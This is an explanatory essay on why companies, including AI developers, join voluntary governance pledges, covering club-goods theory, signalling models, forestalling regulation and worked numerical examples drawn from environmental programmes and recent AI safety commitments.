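# Why companies join voluntary governance pledges: reputation, club benefits and the prospect of regulation

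## What a voluntary pledge asks of a company, and why joining is a puzzle

A voluntary governance pledge is a public promise by a company to meet a standard that the law does not require in that form. Chemical makers have promised to take extra precautions against accidents, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have promised to test their systems for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A pledge's sponsor, the body that writes or hosts it, may be a government, an industry association or a civil society group. Pledges about AI are few and recent, so most research on why companies join concerns environmental programmes. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of that research, traces the earliest programmes to Japan in the 1950s and their worldwide spread to the 1990s. By 2010 the most widely adopted programme, the environmental management standard ISO 14001, had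 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries.

Joining is a puzzle because a company that signs pays the cost itself, whether for filters on a chimney or months of safety testing before a product goes on sale, while many others share the benefit. Everyone downwind breathes the cleaner air, including the staff of a rival that fitted no filters, and every AI developer gains if careful testing prevents a disaster that would turn the public against the whole industry.

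An example with invented numbers shows why a company might not sign. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and each company that adopts the promised measure pays 5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every company in the industry, including itself. If all ten sign, each receives 10 and pays 5, a gain of 5. But a company that stays out while the other nine sign receives 9 and pays nothing. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for without contributing to it. Whatever the others do, signing costs a company 5 and brings it only 1 in return. If all ten companies reason this way, nobody signs, and each misses the gain of 5 it would have had if all had signed.

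Competition makes joining harder to justify. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, describes safety spending as a cost that lets rivals undercut a company, and argues that when one AI laboratory relaxes its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

With the same numbers, a company would sign if membership brought it a further benefit, worth more than 4, that it would lose by staying out. It would also sign if the true cost to it were much lower than 5, or if its leaders counted the benefit to other people as their own. Most explanations of why companies join are, in effect, claims about one of these quantities.

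A company can also sign a pledge and then do little. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories of a 2023 pledge on what each had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A low score can mean that a company acted without disclosing it, but the spread is wide enough to suggest that signing did not burden every member equally. If signing carries no burden, a company's decision to join needs little explanation. Potoski and Prakash give reasons to think it usually carries some: a sponsor may tighten the standard after companies have joined, and companies that leave can face retribution from customers or campaigners. Joining is hardest to explain when a pledge comes with outside audits, compulsory disclosure or penalties for members that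 cheat.

### Four forms of pledge

Pledges differ in who sponsors them and how far the law backs them. In the simplest kind, a company writes its own promise and can rewrite it when it likes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)*, by METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI systems, dates the AI version to September 2023, when several developers began publishing protocols for how they would evaluate their models for severe risks and what safeguards they would apply. Such promises are weak because outsiders often cannot check them and know that the company may go back on them.

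An industry code has rules that a single member cannot easily change. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a standard example. The American trade association behind it requires its members to take part, so a chemical company's voluntary step is joining the association. Civil society groups write codes too, sometimes in open competition with industry. After environmental groups sponsored the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies forests, the American paper industry set up its own certificate.

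In a pledge made with a government, officials invite companies to sign, but no statute requires them to. Companies know that the government could regulate them instead. The regulatory threat is their estimate of the chance that a binding rule will follow if they do nothing. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as steps to take now while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action".

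A law-linked code is a voluntary code that a statute recognises as one way to show compliance with binding duties. One example is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models that can serve many purposes. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that providers that sign can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by adhering to the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. Signing does not replace the duties, as Kroet (2025) pointed out when the first companies signed, and providers that refuse are still bound by them. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties by other means.

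Free riding is much less of a problem with a code of this kind, because a company has the underlying legal duty whether or not it signs, and only signatories get the convenience. The timing of signatures on a second EU code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content, is consistent with this explanation. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026, just before the legal duty took effect on 2 August.

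Real pledges can mix these forms. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that each company would publish its own protocol.

### Six explanations for joining

One explanation is that members share a reputation. Customers, investors and regulators cannot inspect every company, so they rely on membership as a mark of good conduct. Economists call this mark a club good, a benefit that members can share without using it up and can deny to non-members. In Potoski and Prakash's account, which builds on this idea, members take on the cost of cleaner production and receive outsiders' goodwill in return.

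In a second account, joining is a signal, an observable act from which outsiders can learn something about a company because it is harder for some kinds of company than for others. If a strict pledge is easy for careful companies to meet and hard for careless ones, a signature helps outsiders tell them apart. If the pledge is too easy, the result may be adverse selection, in which the companies that least deserve its good name are the most eager to join.

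Forestalling means acting voluntarily so that a law becomes less likely, later or weaker. Potoski and Prakash cite the George W. Bush administration, which set up voluntary climate programmes in place of mandatory rules. Every company in the industry benefits when a law is forestalled, including those that never signed, so forestalling has its own free-riding problem. It is strongest as a motive for a company so large, or so exposed to the law, that it gains from acting even if others do not. It is plausible in an industry with a handful of leading companies, such as advanced AI.

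A company may instead expect a law and want to influence its wording. Legislators can use a pledge as a draft, and a company that already meets its terms then has an advantage over rivals that do not. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceived the White House's 2026 AI pledge and circulated the draft. That gave Meta an opportunity to shape later rules, though authorship alone does not prove that this was the aim.

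Two rival explanations involve no strategy. Perhaps the company would have acted anyway, because the measure pays for itself or its customers already insist on it, and signing only advertises existing practice. Or its leaders or staff may believe in the aim and accept the cost for that reason. This second explanation is close to what Potoski and Prakash call the sociological perspective, in which companies in the same industry teach one another what counts as proper behaviour.

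On the stepping-stone view, pledges make later law more likely by supplying text, evidence and supporters for it. A company that signs a pledge to avoid a law could therefore help bring that law about.

### Two meanings of "preemption"

Scholars of pledges often call forestalling regulation "preemption". In American law the word has an older and quite different meaning, the displacement of state rules by a federal rule. Prakash and Potoski use both meanings. In their review they describe a "preemption perspective" on why companies join, and in a note in their earlier book *The Voluntary Environmentalists* they explain that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can preempt a state's policy if the state falls below minimum federal standards.

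The confusion is likely in AI policy. According to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) is a proposal that would preempt state AI laws and was not yet in force in July 2026. A company might favour such an override of state law and also sign a pledge in the hope of forestalling federal rules. The override needs binding federal action, whereas forestalling succeeds when legislators do less than they otherwise would have.

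### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about how a company behaves before and after signing, which gives a way to choose between them. The entries below are deductions from the logic of each explanation, not findings.

| Explanation | Who joins | When | How strict the pledge is | Audits | Who leaves | A bill to make the pledge binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
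| Shared reputation | Companies that outsiders judge as a group, especially well-known ones | After a rival's accident or scandal | Strict enough to be credible, loose enough for a large membership | Accept them, since one cheat hurts all | Companies whose own name is worth more than the group's | Divided: it would bind outsiders but end the members' privilege |
| Signal | Careful companies whose care is hard to see | When outsiders' doubts grow | Too costly for careless companies | Seek them | Careful companies, once careless ones have joined | Cool: if all must comply, compliance distinguishes nobody |
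| Forestalling | Companies that a law would cost most | When a law is likely but still avoidable | Just strict enough to satisfy legislators | Resist them unless legislators insist | Any member, once the threat fades | Oppose |
| Shaping the law | Companies near the standard, with influence over its text | Before legislators settle the wording | Close to members' practice, costly for rivals | Accept those that rivals find harder to pass | Companies that lose the argument over the text | Support a copy of the pledge, oppose a stricter bill |
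| Would have acted anyway | Companies already doing what the pledge requires | Whenever a sponsor invites them | No stricter than current practice | Accept them if cheap | Companies that no longer profit from the practice | Little resistance |
| Belief in the aim | Companies with committed leaders or staff | Early, without much pressure | Stricter than outsiders demand | Welcome them | Companies with new leaders, or that see rivals defeating the aim | Support, even if stricter |

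The last column most clearly separates companies that join to forestall regulation from those that believe in the pledge, although a company can safely praise a bill it expects to fail. Audits are a less certain guide, because an honest company may object to their high cost.

### Why motives are hard to identify

The most common finding about who joins, reported by Potoski and Prakash, is that members of environmental programmes tend to be large, sell to the final consumer and have higher emissions. Four of the six explanations predict that a big, well-known polluter will join, because it has a reputation to protect, a reason to reassure outsiders, and probably both the most to lose from a strict law and the staff to influence one.

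In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 appealed most to companies with middling environmental records, and less to those with the best or worst. This is some evidence against the idea that members simply sign up to what they already do, since the companies with the best records should then have been the keenest. But a company with an excellent record may have better ways to advertise it and not need a certificate.

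Nobody can observe what a member would have done without the pledge, either. Something researchers cannot see, such as a new chief executive who cares about pollution, may cause a company both to join and to clean up. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with AI pledges, and recommended that signatories report the actions they took, partly to make clear whether companies had changed course at all.

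The benefits of joining can be hidden as well. The EPA promised no favours to companies in its 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals. Yet Potoski and Prakash cite research by Innes and Sam that found inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for non-participants. Penalties for staying out may matter more than rewards for joining. Investors who give a company no credit for signing may still penalise it for staying out if its competitors have all signed, so companies that join later may have different reasons from those that joined first.

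Companies' own explanations can't settle why they join, because those explanations are also public relations. In March 2026 the White House press release *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) announced a pledge on the power costs of data centres and included endorsements from executives. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said the company was "proud to have signed" and welcomed the administration's leadership. An executive who had signed only to avoid a new law would have had good reason to say the same.

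A company's motives for joining a pledge can be hard to infer from what its leaders say about it. Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both called the White House's September 2026 accord on AI safety "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing the development of the most advanced AI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, spoke as though the job was done. Motives can also be mixed inside one company, where lobbyists may value a pledge because it delays a law and safety researchers because it gets their work funded.

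Stan reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch at which the chief executives agreed the 2026 accord, but neither company signed. Both had signed the White House pledge of 2023, so a general dislike of pledges cannot explain why they refused.

### The main AI pledges

Much of the evidence on AI companies comes from four pledges. The White House announced seven signatories to its pledge in July 2023 and eight more that September, and Wang and colleagues note that Apple joined in July 2024. The UK government announced 16 signatories to the Seoul pledge, and METR counted four later additions. Kroet reported 26 early signatories of the EU code for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed only part of the code. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports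 that six AI companies signed the latest pledge.

| Pledge | Date | Sponsor | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | US government | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | 16 at first, 20 by December 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 10 July 2025 | European Commission | 26 in August 2025; 21 in full and 1 in part in September 2026 |
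| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | US government | 6 |

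## Models of pledges as clubs with a shared reputation

The club theory of pledges starts from James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), which analyses goods that are neither purely private, like a loaf of bread, nor purely public, like national defence. One of his examples is a swimming pool, which rich families own and families with less money share. Suppose a shared pool costs 12,000 a year to run. Ten families pay 1,200 each, and an eleventh would save each of them about 109. With thirty families, one more would save each of the others only about 13, and the pool is already crowded. The club should stop growing when the saving from one more family no longer makes up for the extra crowding. A bigger pool has room for more families, so the club has to choose the size of the pool and the number of members together.

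According to Marciano's *James Buchanan* (2021), Buchanan was arguing against economists such as Paul Samuelson, who thought only a government could provide a shared good because people would understate how much they wanted it and leave others to pay. Buchanan accepted this for large groups, where each person takes everyone else's behaviour as given. But he thought people in small groups would sometimes cooperate without compulsion, because they respond to one another. Advanced AI has only a handful of leading companies, so it is closer to his small group than most industries are.

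### From swimming pools to pledges

Prakash and Potoski applied the theory to voluntary environmental programmes, which they call green clubs, but had to change it. Unlike members of a swimming club, who pay in order to swim, members of a green club pay to produce something for everybody, and only the goodwill they get in return is reserved for them. Most of what they pay is the cost of doing what the club requires, rather than a fee. For ISO 14001, Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) cites initial costs of $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility for setting up a management system and having an outsider audit it.

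A company can adopt a cleaner process without joining a club, and if the process lowers its costs, it keeps the saving either way. The saving may therefore explain why the company cleaned up, but not why it joined. Potoski and Prakash instead attribute joining to the club's name, which only members can use. A club's promise is more believable than a company's own, which the company can rewrite at will. A shared label is also cheaper to publicise than ten separate ones, and every new member helps to advertise it. They compare this to a language, which is more useful to learn the more people speak it.

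Companies advertise their membership. Prakash and Potoski describe factories along a highway outside Toronto with signs announcing their ISO 14001 certificates. It is less clear who is impressed. When Potoski and Prakash interviewed managers at three certified plants, only one regarded the certificate as a signal to consumers, and another doubted that most consumers recognised it. All nine state and federal environmental regulators they interviewed did recognise it, and took it as a sign of some commitment. Twelve interviews are limited evidence, but they suggest that the goodwill a member gains may come mainly from officials and business partners, who have more reason than shoppers to learn what a label means.

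### Attracting members and stopping them from shirking

A green club has to attract members and stop them from shirking, which means enjoying the club's good name without following its rules. Doing one tends to make the other harder. A stricter standard should earn each member more goodwill, but it costs more to meet, so fewer companies will find it worthwhile. Audits, compulsory disclosure and penalties deter shirking, but they also cost money and put some companies off.

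Prakash and Potoski sort clubs by whether the standard is strict or lax and whether enforcement is strong or weak. The table shows what their argument implies for each combination.

| | Weak enforcement | Strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Lax standard | Cheap to join and easy to ignore, so outsiders have little reason to give credit | Members do what they promised, but they promised little; modest credit, many members |
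| Strict standard | Impressive on paper; shirkers share the credit until outsiders notice | Expensive to join; the most credit for each member, but few members |

A company that wants a good reputation with as little spending as possible would prefer a pledge with a strict standard and weak enforcement (the bottom left-hand box), for as long as outsiders believe that members comply. A company that really meets a strict standard needs strong enforcement as well (the bottom right-hand box), because members that don't comply would otherwise damage the reputation they all share.

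The scheme is harder to apply than it looks. According to Cary Coglianese's 2008 review, *The Voluntary Environmentalists* predicts that clubs with strong enforcement will work best, and counts ISO 14001 among them because outsiders certify its members. Yet *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), by the same two authors, had classed ISO 14001 as a club with weak monitoring and sanctions. Coglianese also criticizes the book for dropping the theory after its second chapter and studying only ISO 14001. A study of one club can't show whether differences in strictness or enforcement change who joins.

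The sponsor can also cheat by earning a good name with a strict standard and then quietly loosening the standard, because reputations are slow to change. Potoski and Prakash think outsiders are especially likely to suspect industry associations of this. One remedy is to make the rules hard to change. ISO, for instance, changes a standard only if two-thirds of the members who helped develop it and three-quarters of all voting members approve. This reassures both outsiders and companies that fear the standard will be tightened after they join.

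### The van 't Veld and Kotchen model

In a working paper also called *Green Clubs*, Klaas van 't Veld and Matthew Kotchen (2010) built a formal model of how big and how strict a club should be. They found that the answer depends on who sponsors the club.

They imagine an industry of identical firms, each selling one unit of a product to one of an equal number of identical buyers. A firm can make the product greener. Call its greenness θ (theta), with zero for the ordinary version. Each unit of greenness adds α to the firm's cost. A buyer values the greenness at f(θ), which rises with θ but more and more slowly. Buyers can't see how a firm produces, so without a club no firm could charge extra for a green product, and none would make one. The club sets a standard θ, checks that its n members meet it and splits its running costs equally, so that each pays c(n). If members charge the most that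 buyers will pay, each has a net gain of

f(θ) − αθ − c(n).

The model includes crowding in the cost term c(n), which falls at first as more members share the fixed costs, then rises as the club becomes harder to run and police. Van 't Veld and Kotchen put crowding on the cost side for convenience. They get the same results if a large membership instead lowers what buyers will pay, for example because a widely used label has less snob appeal.

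The public good is the members' total greenness, nθ. Everyone enjoys it, including people who bought the ordinary product, so nobody pays extra for that part of the benefit.

If any firm may join, firms keep joining until joining brings no net gain. Each firm that joins ignores the crowding it causes for the others, which tends to make the club too large, but buyers ignore the benefit to the public, which tends to make it too small. These two effects cancel out at one value of the public benefit. An open club is too large if the benefit is below that value and too small if it is above.

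A government sponsor cares about everyone's welfare. Van 't Veld and Kotchen assume that it must treat companies equally and so can't turn away a company that meets the standard. It could get the ideal club by charging an entry fee when crowding matters more than the public benefit, or paying a subsidy when crowding matters less. But a government often sponsors a voluntary programme because it lacks support for compulsory rules, and it may lack support for taxes and subsidies too. In that case it controls only the standard. Since open entry will wipe out the members' gains whatever the standard is, the government does best to choose the standard that produces the most public good. An environmental group that cares only about the public good makes the same choice, so the two sponsors create identical clubs.

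An industry association wants the highest profit for each existing member. It raises the standard only until the cost of a little more greenness equals what buyers will pay for it, and it stops admitting firms when c(n) is at its lowest. Its club is smaller than the government's and has a laxer standard. The association must also be allowed to turn firms away, which competition law may forbid. Otherwise, open entry would eliminate the profit and the association would have no reason to start a club.

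Van 't Veld and Kotchen conclude that a government that can't control a club's size should sometimes leave the club to industry, and even relax competition law to allow it. This is better when the public benefit is small, because an industry club at least preserves some gain for its members.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the standard is fixed and only the number of members, n, varies. There are ten firms, and meeting the standard costs each member 4. Membership improves a member's reputation by an amount worth 10 − n, so the label loses value as more firms carry it. Each member's net gain is therefore 10 − n − 4, or 6 − n.

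With open entry, firms join until n = 6, where nobody gains anything. An industry sponsor that can close the door maximises the members' combined gain, n(6 − n). It admits three firms, which earn 9 between them. (Van 't Veld and Kotchen's association maximises the gain per member instead. Here that would mean a club of one, because the example has no running costs for members to share.)

If each member also produces a benefit b for the public, the industry club is worth 9 + 3b to society and the open club is worth 6b. The industry club is therefore better for society when b is below 3, though neither club is necessarily ideal. The table shows the sum of the members' gains and the public benefit for two values of b.

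| Members | Net gain per member | Members' combined gain | Value to society if b = 2 | Value to society if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 39 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| 8 | −2 | −16 | 0 | 64 |
| 10 | −4 | −40 | −20 | 60 |

When b is 2, the best club has four members, but the industry club has three and the open club has six. A government could get four by opening the club and charging an entry fee of 2. When b is 10, the best club has eight members, and the government would have to pay each member a subsidy of 2 to reach that size. Open entry gives the best size only when b is 6.

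In this example, the first three firms earn 3 each while they are the only members, and nothing once three more join. If members value the label because it is scarce, they should want to close the pledge to new members or set a standard that latecomers find hard to meet.

So far every member has kept its promise. Van 't Veld and Kotchen go on to suppose that the club catches a cheat with probability q each year and expels it for good. A cheat saves the cost of the standard for a year but risks all its future gains from membership. It stays honest if its yearly net gain is at least

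(cost of the standard) × (1 − δ)(1 − q)/q,

where δ (delta) is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today. Put δ at 0.9 and the cost at 4, as before, and ignore what the audits themselves cost. If the club catches half of all cheats each year, a member must gain at least 0.4 to stay honest, and a club of five is safe. If it catches one in ten, a member must gain at least 3.6, and only a club of two is safe. Members of a large club gain little from it and so have little to lose by cheating.

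Van 't Veld and Kotchen conclude from this that weak audits can keep a club small without anybody turning a firm away, provided buyers notice expulsions. No firm will want to join a club that has reached its safe size, because one more member would tempt them all to cheat, expulsions would follow, and buyers would abandon the label. An industry or government sponsor may therefore choose weak audits even when better ones would cost nothing. If buyers don't notice expulsions, cheats will keep joining an open club unless its audits are perfect, and buyers who expect this will pay nothing for the label.

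Weak enforcement therefore does not prove that members joined in bad faith. But the argument depends on buyers following expulsions and working out when a club has grown too big to trust, which is a lot to expect. The plant manager who doubted that consumers had even heard of ISO 14001 would probably doubt that they pay this much attention.

### Limits of the theory

In the model, buyers know nothing about a firm except whether it is a member. This is plausible for a little-known parts supplier but much less so for a famous company. Even local newspapers can distinguish between factories. A manager told Potoski and Prakash that the local paper had reported her plant's ISO 14001 certificate favourably but had given more prominence to an earlier award for preventing pollution. Outsiders also judge the leading AI developers individually, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored the signatories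 of the 2023 White House pledge. Where people pay attention to such scores, membership makes little difference to a firm's reputation, whether its score is high or low. An obscure signatory has more to gain from appearing on the same list as OpenAI or Google.

Reputation can also belong to a whole industry. An explosion at one chemical plant makes people nervous about all of them, and a better safety record helps every chemical company, whether or not it joined the programme. A reputation shared this way isn't a club good, so companies can again free-ride. Potoski and Prakash say this is why some industry programmes aim for universal membership, and why some associations make participation compulsory for their members. They expect large and profitable companies to take the lead, because others' accidents hurt them most, and they see this pattern in the chemical and forestry industries.

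Companies that value a pledge's label for its scarcity want competitors kept out, while companies that share a reputation with the rest of their industry want competitors to join and preferably to be audited. Evidence that early signatories lobbied for or against later ones would therefore be a better guide to their motives than the membership list.

A pledge that every leading company signs is hard to explain with this theory, because it excludes none of the companies that outsiders are likely to compare. In the worked example, the label is worth nothing once all ten firms have it, yet each pays 4 for it. Companies would all sign only if the promise cost almost nothing to keep or they were afraid to be the one that didn't sign. Suppose that customers, investors or officials penalize any firm that stays out. If the penalty is at least 4, all ten firms can end up signing, and none will want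 to be the first to leave. Each is then 4 worse off than if nobody had proposed the pledge. Potoski and Prakash compare membership under such pressure to a regulatory cost. A universal pledge might still separate the leading companies from smaller ones, but the label would then confirm a difference in size that most outsiders could already see.

Governments can offer members a more concrete benefit than a good reputation, which is relief from regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track programme gave members lighter reporting duties and a low priority for routine inspections, according to Coglianese and Nash (2008), in *Government Clubs*. In Europe, Potoski and Prakash report, regulatory relief was an important reason for joining the EU's environmental management scheme. Only members get this kind of benefit, and it needn't shrink as more join, since a factory that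 gets fewer inspections loses nothing when the factory next door gets fewer too. It can therefore explain why companies join a pledge that everyone signs, which a reputation that is valuable only when scarce can't. Signatories of the EU's code for general-purpose AI get the same type of benefit through lighter paperwork.

Bigger rewards don't always bring more members, though. Coglianese and Nash found that the agency's most generous programmes tended to have the fewest members. They argue that an agency takes a political risk when it rewards companies it is supposed to police, so the more it offers, the more strictly it screens applicants. Many companies then decide that the larger benefit doesn't justify going through the stricter screening.

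Van 't Veld and Kotchen also leave out competition between clubs, such as the environmental groups' forestry label and the paper industry's. Potoski and Prakash report that environmental groups condemned the industry's label and that the industry association responded by making its standard stricter, though not enough to satisfy them. In the one-club model, an industry sponsor never tightens its standard in this way, because it has no rival label and its buyers already know what the standard is worth.

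## Models of pledges as signals to outsiders

In the club models, buyers pay for a label because they already trust it. Signalling models start before that trust exists, when outsiders can't see how careful a company is and have to work out how much they can infer from its decision to sign.

### What makes a signal informative

The standard model comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), in which an employer can't tell how productive applicants are but can see how much education they have. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. An amount y of education costs the less productive applicants y, counting effort as well as money, and costs the more productive ones y/2.

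Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant who meets it ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. So if y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants meet the requirement, and the employer is right to believe that applicants who meet it are more productive.

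The result depends on education costing some applicants more than others. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. An expensive pledge can therefore be uninformative. If signing costs every company $10 million, the list of signatories shows only which companies could afford it and thought the publicity was worth the money.

Spence also pointed out that a signal can reveal one quality and not another. A pledge that mostly requires paperwork is easiest for companies with large legal departments to meet, so it may separate big companies from small ones without showing which are careful.

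A stricter pledge does not always give outsiders more information. In Spence's example, raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 means the more productive applicants must get more education, but the employer is no better informed. The employer also learns how productive people are after hiring them, and drops beliefs that turn out to be wrong. Outsiders who judge AI developers have fewer chances to learn because the disasters that safety pledges address are rare, so a careless signatory could pass for a careful one for years.

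### The audiences for a pledge

Signing a pledge benefits a company only if someone who notices can treat it better than its rivals. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, apply Spence's ideas to voluntary programmes and list this as one condition for a working signal. The programme must also be too costly for worse companies but worthwhile for better ones, and have a credible check, usually by an outside auditor.

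Business customers can easily reward a single company by buying from it. Barnett and King cite evidence of signalling in programmes that seem aimed at buyers and suppliers, such as ISO's management standards.

Investors and insurers can price each company separately, but they don't always do so. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. According to a trade magazine that Barnett and King quote, insurers then balked at covering anything involving chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. A chemical company with safe operations therefore had good reason to want a signal of safety that insurers would believe.

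Staff are also an audience for pledges. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that protests and boycotts can raise a company's labour costs by making good employees harder to hire and keep.

Regulators who can't tell companies apart may penalise them together. Barnett and King give the example of toxic waste dumps in the United States. The government could not establish which companies had contributed to them, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. Signing a pledge can also backfire with regulators if it suggests that compliance is cheap and that a strict law would do little harm.

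### Careful and careless companies

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a company gains 5 if outsiders think it careful and nothing if they think it careless. Complying with a pledge costs a careless company 8 but a careful company only 2, because the careful company already does most of what the pledge requires.

If the sponsor checks that every signatory complies, a careful company gains 3 by signing and a careless one would lose 3, so only careful companies sign. Outsiders are then right to trust signatories.

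Without checks, a careless company can sign, ignore the pledge and save the 8. If careful companies still keep their promises, and outsiders know what share of signatories is careful but not which ones, the label is worth 5 times that share.

| Share of signatories that are careful | Value of the label | Gain to a careful company | Gain to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3 | – |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
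| 40% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 30% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 0 | – | 0 |

When 30% of the signatories are careful, the label is worth 1.5, less than the 2 that a careful company pays to comply. In this case of complete adverse selection, the careful companies leave, which makes the label worthless to the cheats as well.

But a pledge can survive even when most signatories cheat. Careful companies break even when they make up 40% of the signatories and gain by staying when their share is higher, though the cheats always gain more. A careful company's decision to stay is therefore poor evidence that the other members are complying.

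Checks can deter cheating without catching every cheat if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the sponsor catches a cheat with probability q, and the cheat then loses the gain of 5 and pays a penalty of 5. If outsiders otherwise trust the label fully, the average gain from cheating is 5(1 − q) − 5q = 5 − 10q, so a cheat loses on average when q exceeds one half. With a penalty of 20, catching slightly more than one cheat in five would be enough. With no penalty beyond the lost gain, the sponsor would have to catch every cheat.

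Careful companies need less watching, because a careful company earns 3 by complying and could earn more by cheating only if q were below one fifth. This makes it more reasonable to assume that they keep their promises, but only where there are some checks.

Even a signal that works can leave companies worse off, as Spence found with job applicants. Without a pledge, outsiders would treat every company as average. In an industry where 70% of companies are careful, that average reputation is worth 3.5 to each company and costs nothing, whereas a fully checked pledge leaves careful companies with 3. They sign anyway, because outsiders would assume that a company that didn't sign was careless.

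### Expelling members

Lenox describes how he and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. Lenox and Nash noticed that only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. They argue that a believable threat of expulsion keeps careless companies from applying.

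The chemical industry's Responsible Care, which let members monitor themselves and expelled nobody in its first decade, tended to attract the dirtier companies. This fits the worked example, but four programmes are a small sample, and they differed in more than their record of expulsions. Lenox himself presents the explanation as speculation.

Expulsion hurts a cheat more if the cheat also loses future benefits, as in van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, or if customers and insurers learn from the announcement that the company is careless. Otherwise it only takes away a benefit that the cheat didn't deserve. Industry associations can't easily add much to this punishment. Lenox notes that fines would worry competition authorities and that a member facing punishment can leave, so most of the penalty in the example would have to come from outside the pledge.

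Careless companies may also join for legal protection, because following an industry's standard practices can help a company argue in court that it was not wilfully negligent, even if its record is worse than average. Lenox compares this protection to insurance. Like insurance, it attracts those who expect to need it, and it can make members less careful after they join.

### The reputation commons

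In the models described so far, careful companies want careless ones kept out of the pledge. They may want careless companies to join if the whole industry shares a reputation. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett call such a shared reputation a "reputation commons", by analogy with a common pasture that any one farmer can ruin for the others.

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989, an executive at the rival oil company Amoco complained of having to "live with the sins of our brothers". Investors behave as though such complaints are justified. Barnett and King cite Jarrell and Peltzman's finding that a recall by one drug company lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

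Barnett and King tested the idea on 735 companies with chemical operations, using 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. They compared each company's share price over the five days after an accident at another company with the price expected from the movement of the overall market. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care in late 1989, then fell to almost nothing.

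If membership worked as a signal, investors should have penalised members less than non-members when another company had an accident. Barnett and King found no sign of this. The harm to other companies depended instead on which company had the accident. Before Responsible Care, accidents at companies in the trade association hurt others more than accidents elsewhere did. Once those companies had joined the programme, the difference disappeared.

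A careful company would therefore have gained from recruiting a dangerous one, even if that company became no safer. Barnett and King suggest that plant tours, advertising and a faster response to emergencies reassured outsiders, though they didn't measure how much members communicated. They also tested the alternative explanation that memories of Bhopal had faded, and found little support for it.

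Admitting cheats to limit the losses from their accidents conflicts with the signalling motive. In the table above, admitting enough cheats to reduce the share of careful members from 100% to 60% leaves each careful member 2 worse off. A careful member benefits overall only if admitting them reduces its expected losses from their accidents by more than 2. A company that outsiders already judge on its own record loses little from those accidents, so it has little reason to admit the cheats.

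In one respect, the study makes it harder to explain why companies joined, because those that stayed out got the same protection. Barnett and King leave the question open. They mention other scholars' suggestion that large chemical companies pressured their suppliers to join, since the industry buys much of its own output, but the evidence for this is a few anecdotes.

### When silence counts as bad news

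Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, explained why a company may have to reveal even mediocre results. Suppose five AI developers have models that pass 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 of 10 safety tests, and each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 6, so the developer with 10 publishes. The average of the silent four is now 5, so the developer with 8 publishes, and the average falls to 4. The developer with 6 publishes next, then the one with 4, and outsiders correctly conclude that the last silent company has the worst score.

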